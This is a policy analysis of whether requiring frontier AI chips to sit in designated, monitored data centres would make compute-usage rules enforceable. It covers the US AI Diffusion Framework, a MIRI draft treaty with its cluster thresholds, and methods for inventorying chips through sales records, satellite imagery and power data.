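# Requiring frontier AI chips to sit in designated cloud data centres: would it make rules on their use enforceable?

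## Why the location of AI chips matters for enforcing rules

A location requirement for AI chips is a rule that the most powerful AI processors may operate only in designated data centres, under stated conditions of access and inspection. Most users would reach the chips remotely, as customers of whoever runs the site. Supporters hope this would make it possible to enforce usage rules, which govern who may use the chips and what they may do with them. Whether it would work depends on what the chips are, who holds them, and how much an outsider can tell about their use.

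### Chips, clusters and rented computing

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the many parallel multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, connected by fast networking so that they work as a single system, called a cluster. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters with their power and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it draws more than 25 megawatts before storage and cooling.

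Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Many more companies use AI chips than own them, because owners rent them out. In a cloud rental, the provider keeps physical control of the hardware and the customer sends it work over a network. Even OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Google and Meta also develop models on their own chips, with no separate provider between them and a regulator.

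AI chips are used for both training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and occupies thousands of chips for months for a leading model. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy takes far less hardware, perhaps a few dozen chips, but so many people were running so many copies that inference already took most AI computing that year. Training a frontier model is therefore conspicuous because of its scale, whereas someone can use a finished model harmfully on a small scale.

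The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. The total is a product of four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × fraction of that peak achieved × running time in seconds

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the second threshold, running at peak speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs well below peak speed. At 40% of peak, it would take about a month.

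Since fleets mix many types of chip, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in AI, by the H100's rate, and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but imperfect, because it relies on paper specifications and because inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In Epoch AI's *AI chips* data for 2026, capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a regulator used operations per second alone to decide which chips the location requirement covers, it would miss part of that growth.

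### What an enforcer has to know

Usage rules differ a good deal in what they demand of the people enforcing them.

One possible rule is a ceiling on training compute, such as a ban on training any model with more than a stated number of FLOP unless a regulator has approved it. The enforcer needs to know how much computing went into a model, but not what the model is for. The formula above gives an upper bound, since a developer cannot have used more compute than its chips could produce at peak output in the days it had them. Enforcement is harder when a developer splits a training run across several accounts, providers or sites, each under the ceiling, because someone then has to work out which pieces belong together and add them up.

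Enforcing a ban on certain customers requires knowing who is behind an account and whether they are passing access on to somebody else, not what the chips compute. US export controls on AI chips are bans of this kind. Sastry and colleagues explain that governments exclude whole countries and organisations because they cannot reliably monitor how buyers use exported chips. This also shuts out harmless research in those places.

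Bans on particular purposes, such as developing weapons, are the hardest rules to enforce. The computation looks much the same whether a model is learning chemistry for medicine or for poison, so the enforcer needs to know about the model, the data and the code, none of which a cloud provider normally sees. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a provider sees roughly how many chips of which type a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. That may be enough to tell training from inference, because inference for customers needs constant traffic, but it is far from enough to identify a purpose. The amount of computing power used does not help much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes limits on military models among the rules that inspectors might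 one day check, but concedes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

### The case for governing through hardware

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom then worked at OpenAI, compared computing power with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found it the easiest to govern, for four reasons.

AI computing power is detectable because a large cluster fills a building up to the size of several football fields, needs its own power allocation and can cost billions of dollars. Only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Computing power is also excludable, meaning that people can be kept from using it, since a chip can do only so much work at a time and its holder can turn users away. Anybody can copy an algorithm once it is published, as the US government learned when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA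 encryption method in the 1970s. Computing power is quantifiable too, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do with talent. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, a figure that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

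Location matters for excludability, the ability to cut off a user's access, because whoever physically holds a chip configures its network connection and can unplug it. A location requirement therefore determines, in effect, who can cut off access. A customer who rents a chip can lose access in the middle of a job, while one who keeps the chip in a private building loses access only if someone takes it away.

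AI computing is spread well beyond a few giant buildings, although its ownership is far more concentrated. More than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, with capacity equal to about 12 million H100s. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, estimates that this is only about 27% of the AI computing deployed worldwide. A regulator who designated only these sites would have to move a great many chips or leave most of the world's AI computing outside them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) concludes that most AI computing probably goes to users other than frontier developers. The designated sites would therefore mainly serve these other users, and the requirement would cover many firms that no usage rule is aimed at.

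Proponents acknowledge other limits. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and an owner might conceal one underground or within another industrial plant. Better algorithms and hardware also steadily reduce the computing needed for any given capability. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most computing for as long as greater scale keeps improving them. This seems right, but it helps only with rules about the most capable models, because reaching any fixed level of dangerous capability will take less and less computing. Baker and colleagues conclude that preventing violations indefinitely is probably not viable, and that oversight of the newest models mostly gives others time to prepare defences.

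Some models need little computing to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A limit on computing low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Controlling computing can also threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and give governments and large firms more power. Heim and colleagues write that "some things are better ungoverned" and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

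### From known locations to enforceable rules

Saying that a location requirement makes usage rules enforceable packs several claims into one. All of these have to hold:

1. The covered chips are in designated sites to begin with.
2. They stay there.
3. The operator of the site, or the regulator, knows who is really using them.
4. Someone can check what the users run, in as much detail as the rule needs.
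5. Someone can stop a forbidden use soon enough for it to matter.
6. Too little computing remains outside the sites to defeat the rule.

When a state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors ask whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete. For AI chips, completeness means that the authorities have accounted for all the covered chips, and correctness means that the chips' users are doing what they declared. Completeness involves getting the chips into the designated sites, keeping them there and limiting what remains outside, while correctness involves identifying users and checking their work. Stopping a violation is a further step, which the IAEA largely leaves to states and the UN Security Council.

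Nuclear inspections suggest that checking whether a state has declared everything is harder than checking whether what it declared is correct. Inspectors historically began by checking correctness. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should verify completeness too (US Department of Energy, 2021). The IAEA has written that the completeness problem cannot be dealt with effectively "without a high level of co-operation with the State".

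A location requirement helps most with completeness. It makes a covered chip's presence in an unlisted warehouse a violation in itself, whereas without the requirement an inspector would have to find out what the chip is computing to tell whether its owner broke a rule. The requirement helps much less with correctness, because it puts chips where they can be inspected but doesn't ensure that anyone inspects them.

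A strong check on one route to violation does not make up for a weak check on another. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their framework from the IAEA's, note that a sensible violator will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of attempts to hide a training run in a known data centre, but only 20% of attempts to hide a data centre. The regime's chance of catching a determined violator is then about 20%. Baker and colleagues call this a rule of thumb, because a hidden data centre may cost far more than a false declaration, and a violator might combine several small evasions that each fall below the threshold for attention. They suggest leaving a margin by setting the threshold for each check lower, for instance at half the overall limit.

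How much computing can sit outside the designated sites before a rule fails depends on the ceiling the rule sets. The H100's rated peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so a cluster of 50,000 could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to pass 10²⁶ operations in the month worked out above. If 12 million H100-equivalents are 27% of the world's stock, the total is around 44 million, and 50,000 is about a tenth of one percent of it. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would therefore fail if one chip in a thousand went missing and ended up in the same hands. To break a ceiling of 10²⁸ in the same month, a violator would need five million H100-equivalents, more than a tenth of the world's stock. Both figures assume that the missing chips work together as one cluster, which is harder when they are scattered. The figures will also date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report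 in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter doubles every nine months, so the same percentage of leakage yields more computing every year.

A high limit on training compute can therefore still work if a fair number of chips end up outside the designated data centres. But a ban on a particular customer or purpose may fail with almost any leakage if the banned activity is running a trained model whose parameters the violator already has, because a few dozen chips could be enough to run it.

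## Versions of the requirement: by country, by site and by form of access

A location requirement can specify the countries where covered chips may operate, the buildings that may house them, or the kind of company that may own them. Governments and researchers have proposed all three, for different reasons.

| Design | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Usage rule it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| By country | Chip exporters and companies with data centres abroad | Putting more than a set amount of computing in less trusted countries | Bans on certain users, and on frontier training outside allied countries |
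| By site | Anyone with more than a small cluster, governments included | Running covered chips outside declared, monitored facilities | A ceiling on training compute |
| By form of access | Chip sellers and small buyers | Selling chips outright to small buyers, who would rent instead | None yet, but it would make later rules easier to enforce |

### By country: the US AI Diffusion Framework

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on where companies could build large AI clusters. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to anyone in any country, and another to send the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models. BIS wanted the clusters that train such models to be in places with "comparatively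 low risks of diversion or misuse", and pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. But BIS also thought US developers might need clusters abroad to keep their lead, and that foreign firms would find good uses for AI that American ones would miss, so it rationed chips to most of the world instead of banning them.

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could get chips fairly freely. BIS would normally refuse licences for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for companies headquartered there. Every other country had an allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed,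 in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the allowance was roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences within the allowance and refuse them beyond it, though a government that gave the US suitable assurances could get up to double. A buyer wanting up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not need a licence.

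Fifty thousand H100s are enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month, so a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have trained a frontier model of the time. The allowances limited how much computing power a country could build up, but BIS needed a separate rule to prevent frontier training there.

Large operators could avoid individual licences by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS had approved in advance to receive chips at particular data centres. Those with headquarters in the US or an allied country could apply for a universal version, valid in most of the world. Holders could install no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the US and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

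For a US company with a million H100-equivalents, that meant keeping at least 500,000 at home and at most 250,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group. It would have needed at least four such countries to use the full 250,000. Because the limits were shares of its total chips, a company could keep expanding abroad as long as it also expanded at home. The limits covered chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries. For developers that mostly rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the burden would therefore have fallen on their cloud providers.

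To check what share of a company's chips is abroad, an enforcer has to know the company's total as well as the number abroad. The rule therefore required approved companies to report their chips at each facility every six months and to let BIS audit their records and sites. It measured the half required to be in the United States only on the reporting dates. The system relied heavily on companies' own reports, which is less worrying with a few well-known cloud providers than it would be with thousands of small firms.

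Companies from elsewhere could apply for approval one country at a time. Once approved, each could install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in that country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 by 2027. They had to show BIS that they could verify the chips had stayed in the country, and BIS might first seek assurances from the government there. These chips did not count towards the national allowance of 50,000 H100s, so a country with several approved operators could have had many times that number. This suggests BIS was more concerned about who ran the data centres than the national ceilings alone would indicate.

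As a condition of approval, companies could not train the most advanced closed models outside the allied group, or rent out chips for such training to a company from outside it. They could fine-tune such a model abroad if this took no more than a quarter of the computing used in its original training. BIS exempted any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best openly published one. It also did not restrict inference, so approved companies could still rent out chips for inference and sell access to finished models. The location limits therefore supported a rule about training but did very little about harmful use of existing models.

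### Withdrawal, and the drafts of 2026

Companies never had to meet these limits. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as its main reasons that the requirements would have burdened companies and "stifled American innovation", and would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes another BIS statement that called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". This was a fair complaint, since the rule had three kinds of approval, each with its own quotas.

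Formal repeal took much longer. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in force, although Commerce was acting as if it had been repealed. BIS removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The most detailed location limits any government has adopted for AI chips thus produced no evidence about whether companies would have complied or whether BIS would have detected violations.

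Commerce did draft a replacement. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March that it would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The conditions became stricter with the size of the order, according to TrendForce, a market research firm, which cited a Reuters report on the draft:

- Even an order of under 1,000 chips could need a licence.
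- A foreign company seeking up to 100,000 might need assurances between its government and Washington.
- An installation approaching 200,000 might also have to admit US inspectors.

Exemptions were possible, but they would have required the manufacturer to monitor the chips after export and the buyer to run software that stopped the chips from forming large clusters.

Tiers like these have some advantages over national quotas. No government is placed in a second tier, and scrutiny increases with the size of what a buyer could train. But they also encourage buyers to split a large purchase into small ones. The software was presumably meant to counter this, since small lots of chips are far less useful for frontier training if they can't be connected, but it would have run on machines the buyer controlled. Counting chips also makes the limits looser as chips improve. A limit of 200,000 chips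 allows 200,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, and about 460,000 if they are as fast as Google's TPUv7.

Commerce sent the draft for White House review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An administration official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) described the discussions about the draft as preliminary.

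The rule that BIS did issue in November 2026 went back to naming countries. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster explain. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian firm and an American one could therefore run identical data centres side by side in Johor under different rules. BIS apparently considers the operator's nationality a better guide to the risk of diversion than the location.

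### Chips that never leave the United States

US export law does not cover a chip that is sold, installed and used inside the United States. According to the GAO, the statute behind these rules lets Commerce control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company that buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Ohio does none of these things. This gap is large because most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. An American developer could move its cluster to an unmarked warehouse in the next state without needing approval from any export official.

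The Diffusion Framework did apply indirectly to American data centres. A company that wanted universal approval had to accept conditions on all its chips, and the ban on renting chips to foreign companies for frontier training covered those in Virginia as well as those in Brazil. But a company that kept all its chips in the United States did not need the approval, so it had no reason to accept the conditions.

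A lawyer writing in the National Law Review in 2025 pointed out that once the Framework was gone, no US export control would restrict the rental of cloud computing. A chip's owner needed permission to move it across a border but not to let a foreign customer use it remotely. The November 2026 rule now covers some of these rentals, and BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop such circumvention through third countries. But the US government would still need a different legal basis to control where American companies keep chips for American customers.

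### By site: a draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The strictest of these proposals draws few distinctions between countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a treaty under which the US and China would lead a coalition of states in halting progress towards AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that such a system, built with anything like today's methods, could well cause human extinction. In their view, nobody yet knows how to make it safe, so governments should prevent its development until somebody does, which might take decades.

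The treaty's usage rule would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would both have exceeded the limit, since training them took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations respectively. People could keep using existing models.

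The location requirement is meant to make the ceiling enforceable. Coalition governments would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later reduce the need for visits and allow a wider range of uses.

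This requirement would apply to governments, university departments and small companies as well as to Microsoft. Owners could keep their chips by moving them to a monitored building or having inspectors monitor the building they are already in. They could go on using the chips over a network, but could no longer run them unobserved.

Like Sastry and colleagues, Scher and colleagues count on frontier training needing too many chips to go unnoticed. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and someone who shares their estimate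 of the danger may accept these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the danger remote will see an unnecessary and very intrusive regime, covering even clusters that cost less than many houses in Berkeley.

Controlling where chips are would not be enough, even for those who accept the aim. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the lower rate, or in about fourteen months at the higher rate. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms and verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Those restrictions might be harder to enforce than the ones on chips, because ideas, unlike chips, do not need a building or a power supply.

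### By form of access: renting instead of owning

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks what governments should do now if they might want a regime like this later but aren't ready for it yet. Barnett proposes, among other things, that states restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and make remote cloud access the main way to use AI hardware. Small users would still get computing, while the chips stayed in a limited number of large data centres that governments could keep track of.

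This restricts ownership and lets the large owners choose their sites. The argument for doing it early is that dispersal is hard to undo. A government can order Amazon to admit inspectors to its data centres next year, but it may never find all the chips that ten thousand small firms bought years ago and have since resold. Barnett also notes that the number of chips held elsewhere is growing even while most computing remains concentrated, and an unmonitored training run requires only enough chips, however small their share of the total.

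A restriction on sales does not affect chips already in private hands, although their share of total computing power would shrink quickly. If quarterly additions to computing power kept doubling every nine months, chips sold before the restriction began would make up only about a quarter of the total a year and a half later, but they could still do everything they could before.

The recommendation lacks the detail a regulation would need. Barnett does not say who counts as a small buyer, what conditions cloud providers should have to meet, or what would stop a large buyer from reselling. A cloud provider that does not vet its customers would satisfy it. The recommendation is also in tension with the same paper's listing of AI companies' growing political influence among the threats to future restraint. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are both AI developers and the main cloud providers, and a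 rule that made small firms rent would send them more customers.

### How sure the enforcer has to be

An export control usually aims to keep a rival behind, so it can succeed even if some chips get through. BIS said it wanted to "reduce the risk" that hostile countries obtain the most advanced models. If one chip in a thousand reaches the wrong buyer, the US may lose a little of its lead, but the policy otherwise still works. The US also has to convince only itself that the policy works, and it can change the quotas when the policy fails.

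A government that wants safety rules for its own developers can search premises, demand records and take companies to court. The benefit of adding a location requirement depends on how low it sets the ceiling on computation. If the ceiling is 10²⁶ operations, exceeding it within a month takes a cluster that draws about 64 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few companies have such a cluster and it is hard to hide, so requiring companies to register large clusters might work nearly as well as a list of permitted sites. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance, such as by relying on legal liability or companies' own safety reports.

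An international halt demands far more, because each state has to be confident that its rivals are complying, including in military data centres that they would rather not show anyone. About 500 H100s running together for a month would be enough to break a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. They would make up roughly one 90,000th of the world's stock and draw well under a megawatt. A rate of leakage that is tolerable under export controls would therefore defeat a halt. If supporters of a halt are right about what is at stake, a single undetected violation could also do irreversible harm.

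Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer, slow or halt AI development. This is true of much of it, such as chip registers, inspectors and tools that tell training from inference, but less true of which chips the rules have to cover. A domestic regime for frontier developers could reasonably ignore any cluster of a few hundred chips, and a later halt would then have to start by finding all of them. Restricting small buyers' purchases beforehand would make that search much easier, but it would mean asking hospitals, universities and start-ups to give up owning their hardware years before any usage rule applied to them, and such a rule might never apply.

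## Choosing, finding and moving the chips

Before a government can move chips to designated sites, it has to decide which chips the rule covers and find them. A lower threshold for inclusion leaves less computing power outside the sites, but officials have to search more places.

### Which chips to cover

The simplest test is how fast a single chip is. US export controls separate AI chips from other chips, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect inspectors would probably do something similar. Sellers can apply the test by reading a specification sheet, but it does not measure how many chips a buyer has. Someone could build a very large cluster elsewhere from chips just under the threshold, while a single fast chip on a researcher's desk would have to go to a designated site. Nvidia already sells a desktop computer, the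 DGX Station, containing one of its powerful GB300 chips, as Parshall notes in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

A test of cluster performance adds up all the chips in one place. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. They see no "bright line" between AI chips and others, so they count any hardware that could train or run AI models once there is enough of it. A building with three eight-chip H100 servers would have to be a monitored facility, and so would one with a single GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The test also covers hardware bought for other purposes. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s, so the definition, read literally, would cover a gaming café with about 50 of them. An annex could exempt gaming cafés, but evaders might then disguise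 their clusters as cafés.

The draft treaty also limits the memory attached to the chips to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. The limit is aimed at people who might train one model across many small sites. In the usual method, each site must hold a complete copy of the model in its chips' memory, so the limit restricts the model's size. A developer could compensate by training a smaller model for longer, but that takes more computing. A memory limit would also cover chips that are slow at arithmetic but good at running large models. It would not cover the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor, and Parshall thinks a determined state might add memory to the chips' boards.

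Network links are the hardest thing to measure in advance. Under the draft, chips in separate places still count as one cluster if they work on the same job, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Scher and colleagues chose this figure because home internet connections are slower. But a seller can't know how a buyer will connect the machines, and Parshall calls the restriction "unenforceable at the time of sale". Inspectors could apply it only to machines they had already found. The restriction would also do little to slow training across several sites, except where the sites are very small.

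Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, since a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time. Baker and colleagues add that the threshold's size relative to the world's computing matters as well as its absolute size, because a small enough share falls within the checks' margin of error.

### What 16 H100-equivalents can do

Scher and colleagues chose 16 by asking how long an unmonitored cluster would need to reach their limits on training. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The calculation goes like this:

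1. One H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.
2. Sixteen can perform 16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 3.17 × 10¹⁶.
3. At 50% utilisation, they perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶.
4. To reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, they need 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
5. To reach 10²⁴ operations, where the ban begins, they need a hundred times as long, which is 731 days, or two years.

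At 40% utilisation, the times rise to 9 days and two and a half years. With 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs half as fast, the original times double to about 15 days and four years.

An unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the lower limit in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10²² operations have so far seemed harmless. They rely on a banned run being impractical because it would take two years. But the draft also bans anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. Someone with a legal cluster of 16 H100s could download a model and break this ban in 73 days.

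If the limit is in H100-equivalents, newer chips do not shorten these times, because a laboratory can keep fewer of them. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips equals about 18 H100s, according to Parshall, so a laboratory could keep two eight-chip H100 servers but not one eight-chip B200 server. If the limit were 16 chips of any type, however, the times would shrink with every generation. Sixteen B200s equal about 36 H100s and would need just over three days to reach 10²² operations and under eleven months to reach 10²⁴.

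Falling prices will make the limit harder to defend. Parshall estimates that computing per dollar improves 1.37-fold a year. If that continued, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $140,000 by 2029, and the rule would cover many more small firms and perhaps some enthusiasts.

Better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to one after about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt whether governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

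### Where the chips are now

Much of an inventory would involve a handful of companies. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, and that Google held the most, mainly because of its own TPUs. Four or five customers also accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's ownership estimates.

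Inspectors can't locate chips from ownership figures alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not break its totals down by location, and American companies often build data centres abroad. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China, and it puts a significant minority of the world's computing under "Other", meaning owners outside the main groups it tracks. Those owners would probably be the hardest to find.

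In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China 15%, according to Epoch AI. Based on companies' published plans, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects 48.5 gigawatts of AI-oriented data centres by 2030, in only 391 facilities. The US would have 73% of that capacity, and the ten largest national markets 93%. China's share would be about 5%, which may partly reflect how little its companies disclose. On these figures, a location requirement could cover most of the capacity if the US government alone cooperated, and most of the world's large sites if ten governments did.

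Among the largest sites, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has that of just over a million. Amazon's New Carlisle site, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta each have the equivalent of between 750,000 and 820,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

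Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its database of 99 sites covered about 46% of the world's deployed AI computing in December 2026. That is well above Liang's July estimate of 27%, partly because researchers have found more sites and partly because the sites keep growing. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Adding sites brings diminishing returns, as coverage was already 44% in September with 86 sites.

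Even if large sites hold a high share of the chips, the rest may still be numerous. By November 2025 manufacturers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the stock has grown a great deal since. If a government found 99% of those 15 million, it would miss 150,000, enough to fill more than 9,000 clusters at the limit of 16. Working together at half their peak speed, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in under two hours and 10²⁶ in about eight days. A regulator who reports 99% coverage may therefore have missed enough computing to train a frontier model, though whether anyone could make scattered chips work together in this way is a separate question.

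### Taking the inventory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on detecting secret data centres. Such centres may be hard to spot, and one training run might use several buildings, whereas nearly all the chips come from a few factories. This makes new chips easier to track than those already sold. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues would start by requiring everyone with a cluster above the threshold to report it.

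Officials would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A university that bought 200 chips and reported 120 would have to explain what happened to the other 80. Scher and colleagues think even classified government projects probably got their chips through channels that left some record. Foreign inspectors could check only samples of the records, which would expose fewer commercial secrets.

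Sales records have gaps, though. Epoch AI explains that chip makers often deliver to a company that assembles servers, so the first buyer in the records may not be the one that uses the chips. Chips can also take weeks or months to start running, and some break or are resold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range wide enough to suggest that the chips are hard to track. A 1% error in the records would be enough to hide the 150,000 chips in the example above.

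Satellite images provide a check that does not depend on owners' honesty. Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They usually begin with a tip from a news story or a permit. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognised the company's style of building.

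Epoch AI uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat a building's cooling equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. For one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, it estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the water flow stated in a permit implied. Epoch AI finds that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is impressive accuracy for satellite images, but it can't replace a count, because an error of that size could conceal tens of thousands of chips at a site with 100,000. The method is also hard to apply to some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

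Electricity records help to find large sites that satellites miss or misidentify. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to places that use unusual amounts of power, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. They consider power data of little use for finding clusters smaller than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Parshall is more hopeful that measurements from inside the grid could reveal much smaller clusters.

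Interviews can fill some of the remaining gaps. Data centre builders, cooling engineers, equipment suppliers and operators may know of a site that is missing from the register. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues would also use undercover sales and monitor the black market and chip repair shops. Somebody would have to visit the site to confirm any lead.

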